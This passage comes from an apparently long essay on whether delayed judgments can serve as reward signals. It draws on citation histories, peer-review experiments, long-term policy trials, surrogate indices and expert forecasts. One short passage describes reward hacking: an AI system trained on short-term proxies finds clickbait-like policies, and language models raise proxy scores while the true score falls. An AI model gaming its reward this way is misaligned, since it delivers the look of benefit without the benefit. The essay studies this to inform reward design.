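This is fairly strong evidence that better information can systematically change expert opinion. A reward based on proposals would have favored the AI's ideas, but their advantage disappeared after about 100 hours of work on each. Replacing the first reviewers with a language model might introduce a different bias. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with experts, such models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty when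 reviewing.

The projects were all about methods for prompting language models, and researchers can test such methods unusually quickly. The reviews of the finished work were also early judgments. A method that fails in a three-month project may work two years later on a stronger model, and one that succeeds may never be useful to anyone else.

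## Citation histories and peer review

The reviewers who scored those finished projects couldn't know whether anyone would still be using the results in twenty years. For older papers, citations partly show whether people kept using the results. Researchers list the earlier work they draw on, and databases now cover more than a century of papers, so one can track the attention a paper received year by year.

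People who evaluate science rarely wait decades to judge a paper. They count its citations over a fixed period after publication, called the citation window. This normally lasts up to three or five years, according to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (Ye and Bornmann, 2016). A developer who trains a reward model on citation counts also has to pick a window, and a short one could favor the wrong papers.

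### Papers that wake up late

Some papers receive little notice for years and then many citations. Bibliometricians, who study publication records, call this delayed recognition and the papers sleeping beauties. To find them, researchers used to decide in advance how long a paper had to go with few citations and how many it then had to receive. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced these rules with a single number, the beauty coefficient B.

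To calculate it, plot the paper's citations for each year and draw a straight line from year 0, the year of publication, to the year with the most citations. For every year up to that peak, take the gap between the line and the actual citations. Divide the gap by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and add up the results:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t from 0 to the peak year

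Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year.

If a paper's yearly citations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the line climbs by 2.5 a year, so the gaps are 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 0, and B is 15. A paper with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 citations lies on its line and has a B of 0. Citations that climb quickly and then level off can give a negative B.

Because of the division, early citations greatly lower a paper's B. With 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 citations, the gaps add up to 12, but dividing each by 2 brings B down to 6.

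B combines the length of the sleep with the height of the peak. For a paper with no citations before its peak, B equals the height of the peak times (t − 1)/2, where t is the peak year. A paper that gets its first 100 citations in year 11 therefore has a B of 500, and so does one that gets its first 10 in year 101. Most people would probably say the first paper mattered more.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers from all the natural and social sciences. A B of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, and the top 1,000 papers start at 318. These are some of the highest values:

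| Paper | Published | Woke up | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Wilson on statistical inference | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

Scientists publish far more papers now than in 1935, which means more citations overall, but at least in physics, this growth alone doesn't explain why citations to some old papers rise so late. Ke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the citations of 384,649 physics papers while keeping the order of events in time. The highest B after shuffling was 30, while one physics paper from 1951 had a B of 1,722 in the real data.

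The values also run continuously, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so the measured frequency of delayed recognition depends on where one draws the line. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020), in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*, note that users of B choose the cutoff themselves, and consider this a strength. Using their own criteria, Ye and Bornmann found 126 cases among 166,870 natural science articles from 1980, or 7.6 per 10,000. An earlier study they mention found 1.3 per 10,000 papers.

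A developer would probably care more about the chance that a neglected paper will later be cited often. Van Raan (2015) comes close to measuring this in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*. He found 1,035,533 physics papers that had averaged at most one citation a year for ten years. Over the next ten, 389 of them (about one in 2,700) averaged at least five a year, 41 averaged at least ten, and seven averaged at least twenty.

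Rewarding neglect in science would be as bad an idea as rewarding rejection in art. Earlier work found that a paper's chance of becoming widely cited falls rapidly the longer it goes with few or no citations.

### Why papers wake up

The new readers often come from another field. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest B, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. In 1977, for example, Wayne Zachary published an anthropology paper about conflict and division in a small group. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years. Then network scientists adopted the group's social network as a standard test for methods that detect communities, and citations of the paper rose sharply.

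Anthropologists in 1977 may not have misjudged the paper. They had no use for a test of methods that nobody had yet invented, and asking a thousand more anthropologists wouldn't have changed that. A reward model could have anticipated the paper's importance only by predicting what a different field would need decades later.

Van Raan found that more than half of the sleeping beauties he studied were application-oriented. One was a theoretical paper from 1994 on flat honeycomb structures of silicon atoms, by researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT. It was rarely cited for almost 15 years, until researchers working on graphene, a similar material made of carbon, took an interest. If delays like this held back useful technology, they harmed more than the authors' reputations, though citations can't show how much sooner anyone could have used the work.

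Researchers have proposed many other causes, including conflict with existing theory, poor communication by authors, an author's low status and the amount of literature. A reward model that evaluates every paper equally thoroughly might help with the last three, but one trained on the judgments of scientists who accept the existing theory would probably give low scores to papers that conflict with that theory.

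Researchers are sometimes slow to see the connection between two papers. Zhao and colleagues examined about 940 million pairs of papers that had been cited together and found 1,196 pairs that were seldom cited together for at least ten years and then cited together often. Only 128 of the 1,267 papers in these pairs were sleeping beauties themselves. A reward that scores each paper separately would miss most of this kind of delay.

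### Forecasting citations from the first five years

Sleeping beauties are rare enough that a forecast could ignore them and still be right about most papers. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built a model of citation growth on three assumptions. Papers with many citations are easier to find and so attract more. Every paper's novelty fades. And papers differ in fitness, meaning how strongly other researchers respond to them. Together these give a formula for the total number of citations c at time t:

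c(t) = m × (exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant m is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set to 30. Each paper then has three parameters of its own:

- **Fitness (λ)** alone determines the paper's lifetime total, which is m × (exp(λ) − 1).
- **Immediacy (μ)** determines how soon the citations come. The bulk arrive in roughly exp(μ) years if t is in years.
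- **Longevity (σ)** determines how slowly they die away.

Suppose two papers both have a λ of 1 and a σ of 1, so each will eventually collect about 52 citations. For the first, exp(μ) is 5 years, and for the second it is 20. After five years the first has about 19.5 citations and the second about 2.6. A developer using a five-year window would give the first paper more than seven times the credit, although both will eventually have the same number of citations.

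Wang, Song and Barabási fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s and predicted their totals 25 years after that. The actual total fell within the predicted range for 93.5% of the papers. Many of those predictions may still have been imprecise, because the range widens when a paper's early record is hard to interpret, and a forecast of "between 5 and 80 citations" could count as a success.

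Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis. For 14.75% of papers, the fitting procedure produced unreasonably large parameters and enormous prediction errors. They found that short-term citations alone predicted long-term citations better than the model did.

In *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's creators attributed these errors to overfitting, meaning that the model had followed the quirks of a small amount of data too closely. They argued that standard methods prevent overfitting and that their model beat the simple forecast even without those methods. Neither side disputed that early citations help somewhat in predicting later ones.

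The papers a developer would most want to identify are harder to forecast. Wang, Song and Barabási say that their model can't account for delayed impact, such as the surge of interest in Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on networks four decades after publication. They also report that early and late citations correlate for most papers, but not for the papers that end up most cited.

*Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) extended the test to 50 years, using 4,669 physics papers from 1960–68 sorted into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. Papers in the fastest group received more than half of their citations within two years, while those in the slowest group, 374 papers or 8% of the sample, received only 7% of theirs in that time. The groups had similar numbers of citations two years after publication, but after 50 years the slowest group was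 well ahead, and a paper in it had about a 60% chance of being in the top tenth of the sample. The growth model worked well for the two faster groups, but its predictions for the slowest were off by about 40% on average, even with ten years of data.

Reia and Fontanari conclude that short-term citation counts are essentially worthless for evaluation. I think their data support a weaker claim, because the sample included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, which had already screened out about four-fifths of the journals' papers. The slowest group had also moved ahead by year ten, so a ten-year window would have caught some of what a two-year window missed.

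### Novel papers start slowly

The forecasts show that early citations are unreliable, but not that they are biased. To be biased, they would have to undervalue papers that share a trait visible from the start. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, identified novelty as such a trait in a study of 661,643 papers published in 2001.

They measured novelty from each paper's list of references. A paper made a new combination if it cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. The combination counted for more if other papers rarely cited the two journals alongside the same third journals. One paper, on how the epilepsy drug valproic acid works, cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, linking a journal on gene expression with journals on psychiatry and other subjects, and they put the paper in the top 1%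 of its field for novelty.

About 89% of papers made no new combination. The table compares the papers that did with those that didn't, after adjusting for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. "Highly novel" means the top 1% of a field.

| | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being in the top 1% for citations after 15 years | 13% higher | 57% higher |
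| The same, counting only citations from the paper's own field | about 10% lower | no clear difference |
| The same, counting only citations from other fields | 37% higher | 95% higher |
| Shortest window that shows a clear advantage | 9 years | 4 years |
| Impact factor of the journal | 10% lower | 17% lower |

A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations to its papers from the previous two years.

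Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in citation windows shorter than three years. Random error can't easily explain this reversal, since it would shrink the advantage of novel papers but not turn it into a disadvantage. More careful counting wouldn't help, because the missing citations hadn't been made yet. This is the best citation evidence that early recognition is biased as well as noisy.

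The cause of the delay is less clear. Scientists may resist unfamiliar approaches, or they may need more time to build on them, especially in other fields. Publication in a lower-ranked journal could also hold a novel paper back, but Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found the same delay among papers in high-impact journals. Resistance and slow follow-up work would have much the same effect on a reward trained on two-year citation counts.

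The measure of novelty counts a new combination only if another paper reused it within three years, which favors ideas that had already caught on a little. The results held when the researchers dropped that rule and when they changed how they scored novelty. But the delay didn't show up reliably in the arts and humanities, where the database covers less of the literature. A list of journals is also a crude guide to what a paper contains.

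The effect is also modest. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, odds 57% higher raise that chance to about 1.6%. Highly novel papers were also more likely to end up among the least cited tenth. A developer should therefore use a longer citation window, or correct short-term counts for novelty, instead of heavily rewarding unusual references.

### What reviewers recognize

Citations take at least a year or two to accumulate, but reviewers judge a paper before it appears. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested its reviewers' consistency in 2014 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, but only 22, about half, were accepted by both.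 If the committees had chosen at random, the overlap would have been about a quarter.

The conference had grown much larger by 2021, when it repeated the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a second round of reviewing would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

More reviewers can average out most disagreement like this. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how strict each reviewer was, reflected opinions that other reviewers didn't share. But they warn that consistent decisions can still be wrong, since two committees that only counted references would agree perfectly. They add that if reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to be inconsistent, so that no type of paper is rejected every time. The strange but excellent story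 in the toy model had the same problem, since it could get in only through a rater's error.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with citations. They found counts for all 414 accepted papers and traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones:

| What reviewers scored | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential impact | Accepted | 0.16 |
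| Confidence in their own review | Accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 |

The first figure is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. One rejected paper later got more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Part of the contrast is statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Suppose that scores and citations both followed bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions, and that the conference accepted the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is lower, but its standard error is also 0.05, so the difference could be partly luck. The 584 untraced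 papers add uncertainty, because many probably received few citations or none.

A developer should hesitate to push a model toward ever higher review scores. The scores seem useful for weeding out weak papers, but once a paper is good enough to accept, a higher score does little to predict how much other researchers will use it.

Oddly, reviewers' confidence predicted citations best. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. Another possibility is that reviewers feel surer about popular topics, which have more researchers to cite the work.

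In a second comparison, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, including The BMJ, in 2003 and 2004, as Bloom (2014) describes in *Peer review and gatekeeping*. The three journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the accepted papers received more citations on average than the rejected ones. Rejected papers that had gone to reviewers were also cited more than those that editors had turned down immediately. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

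That last result is less damning than it looks. The journals accepted only about 8% of the manuscripts that were eventually published anywhere, so picking at random would have caught about one of the top 14 on average, and would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The journals' judgment helped on average, but there is no sign that it helped them pick out the top papers. *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), adds that methods which raise average quality may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. The toy model behaves this way, but 14 papers are too few to show that the journals did.

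Accepted and rejected papers are also hard to compare by citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* explains that authors often use the reviewers' advice to improve a rejected paper and publish it later. The improved paper's citations then make the original rejection look like a worse decision than it was. Publication in a prominent journal itself brings extra citations, which make acceptance look wiser.

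### What citation counts leave out

That extra boost is a form of accumulated advantage, and a reward model trained on raw counts would learn from it. The boost may fade, though. Wang, Song and Barabási compared papers of equal fitness in three journals of very different rank. Those in the top journal, *Cell*, were slightly ahead after two to four years, but by year 20 the groups had nearly the same number of citations. However, they had estimated fitness from the citations themselves, so the model partly guarantees this result. Famous authors don't always get early attention, and one of Einstein's papers is among the sleeping beauties.

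Short citation windows probably overrate fashionable papers more often than they underrate neglected ones, so a developer has reason to worry about both errors. Ye and Bornmann also found 5,718 papers whose citations surged early and then faded, about 3% of their sample and 45 times the number of sleeping beauties. The ratio depends on their cutoffs, and fading citations don't always mean that a paper was overrated, because its result may have become so familiar that people stopped citing the source.

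Citations also miss much of a paper's practical use. In *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, Ke (2018) examined 919,000 biomedical papers cited in US patents. Papers with more citations from other papers tended to have more from patents, but the correlation was only 0.23, and the two lists of most cited papers overlapped little. About 6,000 of the papers had patent citations but none from other papers. For most papers, patent citations lagged behind citations from other papers by a median of six years, so a reward for usefulness would need a longer window than one for scientific attention. Patent citations are also an imperfect measure, since inventors don't patent everything and patent examiners add some of the citations.

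When researchers do cite a tool, the count reflects how many people need it. Hummers and Offeman's paper is a recipe for making graphitic oxide, and it became popular once graphene did. A method can collect far more citations than a deeper result that only a few specialists can use. Both counts are accurate, but a model trained on them would learn to rate methods as better science.

Citations also do not establish that a paper is correct. A paper's citation count rises by one whether the citing paper builds on its result, mentions it in passing or refutes it. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Later experiments ruled out the kind of local theory that Einstein had hoped would complete quantum mechanics, yet the 1935 paper is now a classic because it drew attention to the strange connections between distant particles.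 A reward for importance should score it highly, but a reward for correctness would need other evidence, such as replications and checked proofs.

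## Policies judged at once and decades later

A policy's effect and the verdict on whether adopting it was wise can both take decades to settle. The effect, which a trial can measure, is the difference between what happened to people and what would have happened to them without the policy. The verdict also depends on what people value, what else the government could have done, and which risks it could have known about, so a trial can't settle it, though a surprising effect often changes it.

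Governments sometimes allocate places in a program by lottery. The winners and losers of a large lottery are alike on average, so a later difference between them comes either from the program or from chance. Researchers can then compare the program's effect after one year with its effect after fifteen.

### A housing experiment with late gains

Between 1994 and 1998, the Moving to Opportunity experiment enrolled 4,604 low-income families living in housing projects in poor parts of five American cities. A lottery divided them into three groups. The first received a rent voucher that could be used only in neighborhoods with a poverty rate below 10% for the first year. The second received an ordinary voucher with no such limit, and the third received no voucher.

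Early studies of the vouchers found that adults' mental and physical health improved and families were safer, but repeatedly found no significant effect on the earnings or employment of adults and older youths.

Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, followed the families in tax records up to 2012, 14 to 18 years after the lottery. Children who were under 13 when their families won the restricted voucher had incomes in their mid-twenties $1,624 a year higher than the control group's. Only 48% of these families had used the voucher. For the children who moved, the estimated gain was $3,477, or 31% of the control group's average. The ordinary voucher reduced neighborhood poverty and raised incomes by about half as much.

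Children aged 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery did not benefit. Those in the restricted-voucher group later had incomes $967 lower than the control group's, although most of the differences for this age group could be due to chance. The adults' earnings hadn't improved either.

The early studies had therefore correctly measured what they could. Chetty and colleagues also found no effect on children's economic outcomes when they used only the data up to 2008 and didn't separate the children by age. To find the effect, researchers had to wait for later data and think of looking at the young children separately.

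A researcher who splits the data into enough groups will find a "significant" result by luck. But Chetty and his co-authors had predicted larger gains for younger children before they returned to the experiment, based on an earlier study of more than five million families. A test that allowed for the many possible subgroups also gave a probability below 1% of seeing such results if the vouchers had done nothing for young children. They can't say exactly why age matters, though. Children who moved earlier also spent longer in the new neighborhood, so the benefit may grow with each year there, or moving may be harder on teenagers.

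HOPE VI, a larger program, shows a similar pattern. It spent about $17 billion to turn 262 distressed public housing developments into mixed-income neighborhoods, according to the Georgia Municipal Association's *Study* (2026). *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) found that average incomes in these neighborhoods rose while adults in the public housing gained nothing. The early rise presumably came from better-off people moving in. Children who grew up there earned about 16% more as adults, according to Business Report's *Study*. An official who watched average neighborhood income would have judged the program a success early on, but for the wrong reason. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, because the government didn't choose the sites at random.

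### A preschool program with early gains

Tennessee's pre-kindergarten program for four-year-olds had encouraging early results but bad later ones. Some sites had more applicants than places and admitted children by lottery. The children in the trial applied for the 2009–10 and 2010–11 school years, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Pre-K Can Be Bad for Some Kids*.

Children who attended pre-K in Tennessee made greater gains on early achievement tests than similar children who didn't, and their kindergarten teachers rated them as better prepared. But Vanderbilt University's *Pre-K in TN* (2015) reports that the other children had caught up by the end of kindergarten. By the end of second grade, the children who had attended were doing worse on many measures.

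Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, used state records to follow the children through sixth grade, about seven years after the program. Their analysis covers 2,990 children from low-income families. Those who won a place scored lower on state tests from third through sixth grade, and the gap was largest in sixth grade. They also had worse attendance and more disciplinary infractions, though they were no more likely to repeat a year. The gap was statistically significant in math and science by third grade and in reading by sixth, according to *Impact of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program on Children's Literacy* (2022).

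A developer who rewarded preschool designs for end-of-year test scores would have chosen this program over no program. This error is mistargeting, since testing more four-year-olds wouldn't have helped, no rater was biased, and the tests may have accurately measured what the children knew.

The trial doesn't show that preschool in general is harmful. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* explains that about a third of the comparison children went to other programs, such as private preschools or the federal Head Start. The state's program may have been worse than those. Early findings contributed to a 2016 law meant to improve the state's program, so Tennessee was running a different one by the time the sixth-grade results came out.

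The sixth-grade results may not be final either. Researchers measured the incomes of the Moving to Opportunity children in their mid-twenties. The children in the Tennessee trial were about 20 or 21 in 2026, so a comparable figure for them won't exist until about 2030.

### Predicting a late effect from early ones

Officials usually have to decide long before such results arrive. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate a long-term effect by combining several short-term ones. Much like a reward model trained on old works, their method learns from past cases how early observations relate to later outcomes.

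The method needs two sets of records. A trial shows who received the program and what happened to them soon afterwards. A second set, from people outside the trial, contains the same short-term outcomes and the long-term one as well. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Use the second set to predict the long-term outcome from people's short-term outcomes and background. This prediction is the surrogate index.
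2. Calculate the index for everyone in the trial.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

In an invented example, smaller classes raise math scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in math goes with $100 more in yearly adult earnings, and each extra point in reading with $50. The estimated effect on earnings is 4 × $100 + 2 × $50, or $500 a year.

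Three assumptions have to hold for this to be right. The treated and control groups must be comparable, which a lottery takes care of. The second assumption, called surrogacy, is that the program affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes in the index. Among people with the same background and short-term outcomes, those who received the program must then do no better or worse in the long run than those who didn't:

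E[Y | S, X, treated] = E[Y | S, X, untreated]

Here Y is the long-term outcome, S the short-term outcomes, X a person's background, and E an average. The third assumption, comparability, is that short-term outcomes predict the long-term outcome in the same way and equally well in both sets of records.

Athey and her co-authors tested the method on GAIN, a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, officials randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points.

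The researchers then set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover that figure. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The table compares their estimates with those from simply assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
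| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index was very close to the nine-year result, while the simple method's estimate was nearly double that. The program's effect was large at first and then declined. The index could account for the decline because the records from the other places showed how well early employment usually predicts later employment.

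This result is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the target was already known. The early and late outcomes also both measured whether people had jobs. And only the comparison with the nine-year result showed that six quarters were enough. An official with only one quarter of data would have estimated a gain of 1.1 points and might have canceled the program.

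The Riverside data also allowed a direct check of the assumptions. Surrogacy failed with one to three quarters of data but looked reasonable with six. Comparability failed even with six, because people in Riverside had different long-term employment from people elsewhere with the same early records. The method gave a good answer even though comparability was false, but it can't be relied on to do so again.

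If the researchers drop either surrogacy or comparability, six quarters of data aren't enough to tell whether the effect is a loss or a gain. Without surrogacy, it could be anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. If they drop comparability instead, the range runs from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate how far the estimate could move when surrogacy doesn't hold.

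Surrogacy fails when a program works through something nobody measured. Smaller classes may improve social skills that raise earnings but don't show up in test scores. It also fails when a program improves the measure without improving the outcome it normally predicts. Athey and her co-authors give the example of an online advertiser who finds that people who click on informative ads tend to buy the product. A clickbait ad would get many clicks, and so a high predicted value, but few sales.

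An AI system trained on the index could easily find policies that, like clickbait, score well on short-term measures without producing the long-term benefit. Similarly, the language models in Gao and colleagues' experiments raised their proxy scores while the gold score fell. Adding more short-term measures helps, since a clickbait ad does badly on time spent on the website, but the system can search for weaknesses in those measures too.

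The method would probably have failed in Tennessee. Children with better early scores normally do better later, so an index built from tests at the end of pre-K would have predicted a gain in sixth grade. The actual effect was a loss, so the program must have affected the children in some way the early tests did not measure.

Athey and her co-authors want researchers to build a public library of surrogate indices, each tested against known long-term results. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, by Rhys Bernard, Lee and Wang, applies the method to nine long trials in development economics. Such a library would be the most useful resource for anyone building a reward signal for policy, because it could show which early measures predict long-term results for which kinds of program. It would help least with programs unlike any before them.

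### Stockholm changes its mind

Public opinion of a policy can keep changing for years, even when the policy's effects are clear within months. In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial in which drivers paid to cross into or out of the inner city on weekdays. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked residents how they would vote on the charge. Leaving out the undecided, 43% were in favor in 2004 and 34% in 2005, just before the trial began. Four months into the trial, support had risen to 53%. It reached 65% in 2007 and 68% in 2011.

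The obvious explanation is that people saw the charge work. Traffic into and out of the center fell by about a fifth, and congestion dropped sharply. If this explanation were right, Stockholm would be a clear case of later judges having better information.

Eliasson's surveys mostly contradict it. Belief in the charge's benefits rose slightly in 2006 but had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, the share in favor more than tripled from its lowest point. Support also rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid often, so the increase didn't come only from people who enjoyed emptier streets while other drivers paid.

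Some residents may have found that the problems they had feared, such as overcrowded trains, didn't occur. Another likely reason is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever is already in place. From 2006, this bias would have led people to favor keeping the charge instead of resisting it. Eliasson thinks no single explanation is conclusive.

If status quo bias was the main cause, a developer should be wary of using later approval as a label. A reward trained on it would favor policies that people get used to, whether or not they do any good. The reward would also depend on which people the developer asked. In the referendum of September 2006, 53% of voters in the city wanted to keep the charge. Some suburbs held their own votes, but only ones where polls had already shown a majority against the charge. When those votes are added to the city's, a majority opposed it.

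Public support for a policy doesn't always grow with time. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) compares Stockholm, where support for the charge passed 70% in 2013, with Gothenburg, which introduced a similar charge that year. Support in Gothenburg rose from 27% just before the start, but 55% of voters still chose to abolish the charge in a 2014 referendum. By 2016 support was falling again, after the charge went up to fund transport projects, including an unpopular rail tunnel. Börjesson and Kristoffersson consider the charges beneficial to society in both cities, so public approval didn't match measured benefits in at least one of them.

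People's later accounts of how their opinions changed can't replace records made at the time. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. In a 2007 survey, only 13% said they had become more positive about it during 2006. Many seem to have forgotten that they had opposed it.

The effect on traffic was much easier to predict than any of this. A standard transport model had forecast that traffic would fall 16% during charging hours, and it fell 20%. For policies like this one, a developer could reasonably train a system to predict effects and let people decide how much they value those effects.

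### Historians and presidents

When Harry Truman left the White House in January 1953, about a third of Americans approved of the job he was doing. Since the 1960s, surveys of historians have usually placed him among the ten best American presidents.

Historians have advantages over the public of 1953. They can read documents that were secret then, and they know what became of NATO and the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe. Most of them also didn't live through the Korean War, which was a major reason for Truman's unpopularity. That distance may make them fairer, or it may lead them to give too little weight to the harm the war did.

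Like the people who compile lists of great films, historians don't judge independently of one another, since they use the same archives and read each other's books. Academic historians also tend to lean further to the left than the public, which may lead them to judge a Democratic president more favorably.

As with the *Vertigo* polls, the early and late judges were different people, and historians might have rated Truman fairly highly in 1953 too. A ranking also combines hundreds of decisions, from dropping the atomic bomb to desegregating the armed forces, so a reward model can't learn from it which were wise.

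### Experts looking 25 years ahead

A developer could ask experts to forecast effects or verdicts instead of waiting for them. Few old forecasts can show how well this works because, as Open Philanthropy points out, many were too vague to score. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) covers some that were precise enough. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave probabilities that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether certain borders would change. These forecasts cover far longer periods than the weeks or months over which researchers usually test AI forecasters.

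The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 on the nuclear questions, and other forecasters 0.057. Using the overall frequency as the forecast for every country would have scored about 0.08. On borders, specialists did no better than the rest, at 0.097 against 0.092, but both groups beat the score of about 0.13 that the overall frequency would have earned.

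Another measure is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, where guessing would score 50%. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and his co-authors report that the nuclear specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25. Other forecasters' scores fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, scores fell from 86% to 75%. Accuracy therefore declined much less over time on nuclear questions than on borders, perhaps because a country needs particular technology and motives to build a bomb, while borders change for many reasons.

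The sample is very small. Only four specialists answered the nuclear questions in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and only three countries on the lists (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. According to the reply, someone who acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases of proliferation. But Pakistan was the only country to become a declared nuclear power within five years of specialists being asked about it, so the 82% apparently means that nine of the 11 specialists in 1997 gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

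Forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points. Someone who thought an event had a 4% chance of happening in five years would have rounded it to zero, even though the same rate would make it about 18% over 25 years. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of being right. They describe the study as a way to start follow-up work.

It is also hard to tell skill from luck because history happens only once. The nuclear specialists gave Iran an average chance of 52% of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and it didn't become one. They may have been wrong about Iran, or Iran may have come close. Tetlock and his co-authors say that if Iran had built a bomb and a series of other countries had followed, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared quickly.

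Policy advice needs a harder kind of forecast, one that predicts what would happen under each option. In response to the study, the political scientist Paul Poast argued that officials would find it far more useful to know how the risk from Iran would change if the United States eased its sanctions or threatened an attack. A developer could train a system to make both predictions, but the government will choose at most one option, and only the forecast for that option can be scored. Moving to Opportunity avoided this problem because its lottery gave vouchers to some families and not to others, so researchers could follow both groups.

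## Image and writing reward models tested against recognized art

Old paintings and novels allow a quicker test than policy forecasts do, because their reputations have already had decades to settle. Researchers can score these works with today's reward models and compare the scores with those reputations. Few have done this with much care, but several recent studies come close enough to be informative.

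### Asking for an unconventional picture

Developers often tune image generators with reward models trained on people's choices between pictures. PickScore was trained on about 500,000 choices made on a public website, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). The newer HPSv3 was trained on about a million. Its raters followed guidelines that covered both how good a picture looked and how well it fit the prompt.

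HPSv3's developers also screened the raters, who had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence in the raters' agreement. This removes a lot of noise, but Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that it also removes the pictures that divide people, where a taste for unconventional work would show up.

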